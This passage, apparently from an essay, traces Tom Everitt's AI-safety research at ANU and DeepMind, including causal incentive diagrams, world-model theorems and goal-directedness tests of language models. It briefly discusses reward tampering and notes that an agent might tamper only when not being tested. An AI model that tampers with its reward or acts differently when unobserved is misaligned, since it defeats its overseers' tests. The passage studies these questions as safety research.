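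| 2022 | 4 | Fairness (Ashurst); limits on how agents pursue goals (Farquhar); value of information (van Merwijk); definition of an agent (Kenton, DeepMind) |
| 2023 | 4 | Causal games (Hammond, Oxford); human control (Carey, Oxford); decision theories (MacDermott, Imperial); deception (Ward, Imperial) |
| 2024 | 3 | Intention (Ward, Imperial); causal world models (Richens, Google DeepMind); goal-directedness (MacDermott, Imperial) |
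| 2025 | 3 | World models (Richens, Google DeepMind); predicting agents (Bellot, Google DeepMind); goal-directedness of language models (Everitt, Google DeepMind) |

Everitt probably moved between May 2018 and February 2019, so the comparison below leaves out 2018:

| | 2015–2017 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7 | 20 |
| Papers per year | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Median co-authors per paper | 3 | 3 |
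| Papers Everitt led | 4 | 4 |
| Papers with Hutter | 6 | 2 |
| Papers with Legg | 2 | 7 |

The rate rose by about 70 per cent, partly because of a narrower focus. Including the three excluded papers, all from before the move, raises the earlier rate to 3.3 a year. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that joining DeepMind made Everitt faster. He published three papers a year on these subjects in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. The number rose to six in 2021, and researchers with university affiliations led three of them.

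Teams did not grow much. The mean number of co-authors rose from 3.3 on the seven earlier papers to 4.1 on the 20 later ones, but a single 2021 paper with 18 co-authors accounts for most of the difference. Their membership changed more. Hutter co-wrote six of the earlier papers and only two of the later ones. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote seven of the 12 papers from 2019 to 2021 and none in the next two years.

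### Which changes came from DeepMind colleagues?

Earlier, Everitt and his co-authors proved how an ideal agent would behave, as in their 2016 paper on self-modification. From 2019, they usually started with a diagram of a particular training set-up instead. A diagram supports less detailed conclusions, but designers can draw one for a system they intend to build.

Everitt was interested in causality before he moved to DeepMind. In 2015, he wrote a paper with Leike and Hutter on causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. DeepMind's clearest influence on the later method was Ortega's help with the 2018 causal graphs.

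Everitt and his co-authors had included small simulations in papers from 2016 and 2017, but the larger experiments came from DeepMind colleagues. Leike led the gridworlds project, and Kumar and Uesato led the two papers that used a simulated 3D world. Everitt was a middle author on all three. Nothing at ANU before the move resembles the 3D work.

The reward-tampering paper, by contrast, began with two people from Canberra. dblp lists only Everitt and Hutter as authors of the 2019 version, and adds Kumar and Krakovna for the 2021 journal version. In their 2021 progress report, Everitt and colleagues say they had revised the paper significantly since the earlier versions.

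DeepMind did not require everyone to give up the older method. Hutter, who had worked there since 2019, gave a talk in November 2024 called "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Everitt's change of method therefore seems to have come more from his colleagues than from company policy.

### What counts as an agent

The 2021 progress report listed next steps, including extending the theory to more decisions and more agents, applying it to fairness, and giving decision and utility nodes a clearer meaning. Anyone drawing a diagram still had to decide which parts of a system were agents. This choice matters in the actor-critic example, where a diagram of the actor alone misses an incentive that belongs to the whole system.

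*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test for agency. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it could learn about the change. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this from repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left.

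An experimenter can therefore change how each part of the world works, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its behaviour adapts. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that turns the results into a diagram with the decisions and utilities marked. They prove the algorithm correct under stated assumptions, including that the experimenter has well-defined ways to measure and set every variable. This assumption is easier to meet in a computer simulation than in most real settings.

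Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that created it. A thermostat will not adapt if somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, most trained RL policies would need retraining before they adapted, so the training process counts as an agent and the finished policy generally does not. An incentive in a diagram of training may therefore belong to the training process but not to the finished model. However, a language model that revises its plan when a user describes a change in its task seems to qualify as an agent without retraining.

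DeepMind presented this research as part of its safety work. In a post with the same title, *Discovering Agents*, its alignment team says it looks for ways to avoid systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. The team describes the diagrams as an attempt at a unified theory of how design decisions create incentives. It adds that the diagrams can reveal risks before anyone trains an agent (DeepMind, 2022).

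### What a capable agent must know

The next papers were about what an agent has to learn to be competent. This change of subject traces largely to Jonathan Richens, a DeepMind colleague and co-author of *Discovering Agents*, who led the two main papers. He had already published a paper on harm in 2022 with Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson. The Causal Incentives Working Group summarises it as showing that agents need a causal understanding of the world to avoid harm reliably when conditions change.

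Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The proof recovers the model by watching when the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for correctly saying whether a machine is working, and the machine normally fails 20 per cent of the time. Somebody now tells the agent that there is a probability r that they have broken the machine on purpose. The total probability of a fault is

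r + (1 − r) × 0.2

This reaches one half when r is 0.375, and a competent agent then switches from "working" to "broken". An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can work out that the normal failure rate is 20 per cent, even without access to the machine. With many such interventions, the same method recovers the causes of everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent can't see. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing.

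This helps answer a criticism of causal approaches to safety, that nobody can obtain accurate causal models of complicated systems. If a capable agent already contains such a model, its designers might extract it. But the theorem requires the agent to adapt to changes in every relevant variable, and it covers only tasks, such as classifying images, in which the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. In those tasks, tampering with the environment cannot earn the agent more reward. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further. A 2026 survey, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, cites a follow-up paper. According to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning in the tasks the first theorem excluded.

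Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that does act on its environment. (The version listed for the ICML conference has "need" in the title instead of "contain".) The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Then:

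|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most about 0.08 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.04 for one that can handle 401. The observer gets the estimate by having the agent choose between two goals it cannot pursue together. The agent's choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. A language model given short-sighted training may still have one that it learned earlier.

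The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. It also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. A 2026 paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result.

Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted world models to check an agent's plans for safety. Their result, which came out of research that started with reward tampering, also supports work on making agents more capable. They say it removes a key reason for trying to build general agents without world models, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses it to justify training language models to simulate the environments agents work in.

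Richens and Orseau were still working on related questions in 2026. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites a paper they co-wrote that year on partial world models in language models. Orseau had also co-written the delusion-box paper of 2011.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict what an agent with a world model will do in a new situation. They assume that the agent maximises its expected utility according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions where it was trained.

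Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, one treatment succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and the other for 40 per cent. The AI then has to treat patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that both match everything observed in training. In one, the first treatment works for 80 per cent of the new patients and the second for 20 per cent. In the other, the first works for 40 per cent and the second for 80 per cent. An observer who has seen only the training data cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

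If the new situation resembles common cases in training, the observer can rule out some of the AI's possible decisions, and data from several environments narrow the range further. But if the AI knows that something has changed and the observer knows nothing about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can never show whether an AI regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have fared equally well.

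This limits what safety tests can establish. An agent that never tampers with its reward during testing might still do so elsewhere. The theory can help identify which additional observations would be useful. The earlier influence diagrams avoided this difficulty by assuming that the modeller knew the causal structure.

### Do language models try as hard as they can?

Everitt's other 2025 project measured how much of its ability a language model uses. An earlier measure, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), applied to influence diagrams and was tried out on policies in small MDPs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that such measures confuse effort with ability, because an agent may fail at a task that it is trying hard to do. They define goal-directedness as

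(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic three to five virtual blocks and a noisy measuring tool. They first tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for a block's height. They then simulated how well each model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully. Most models fell short of that level, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

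These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently. A high score is not always desirable, since the researchers think an AI would use unsafe means to achieve a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed. The score also depends on testing the right skills. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability, and supplements behavioural tests by looking inside the model for information about the goal.

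### Why the record is hard to interpret

Everitt's move to DeepMind coincided with the end of his doctorate. New researchers often publish more as they find collaborators and begin to supervise others, wherever they work. Everitt led more than half of the earlier papers but only a fifth of the later ones, which one would also expect of a successful academic. The publication record is therefore not enough to separate the effect of joining DeepMind from that of becoming a senior researcher.

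Interest in AI and its safety was growing as well. New grants paid for more people to work on the subject, and some of them became Everitt's co-authors. He might have published more in 2021 than in 2017 even if he had stayed in Canberra.

DeepMind probably hired people who were already productive, so an average for all AI researchers who leave universities for companies would not settle the question. A fair comparison would need a similar researcher who stayed at a university. Cohen is perhaps the closest match, since he studied related questions at Oxford, but he continued to write with Hutter after Hutter joined DeepMind.

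The two periods also overlap. Two of the seven papers from before the move had DeepMind co-authors, and some work from 2019 must have begun earlier. Counting papers gives a short theoretical result the same weight as a large experiment and leaves out anything a company decides not to publish.

Institutional records add to the confusion. ANU's catalogue entry for the reward-tampering paper lists both Everitt and Hutter under ANU, although both were at DeepMind when the paper appeared (Hutter also kept a position at ANU). In April 2024, dblp still listed Everitt under ANU, at least five years after he had joined DeepMind. Anyone counting papers from either record would credit ANU with research that DeepMind paid for.
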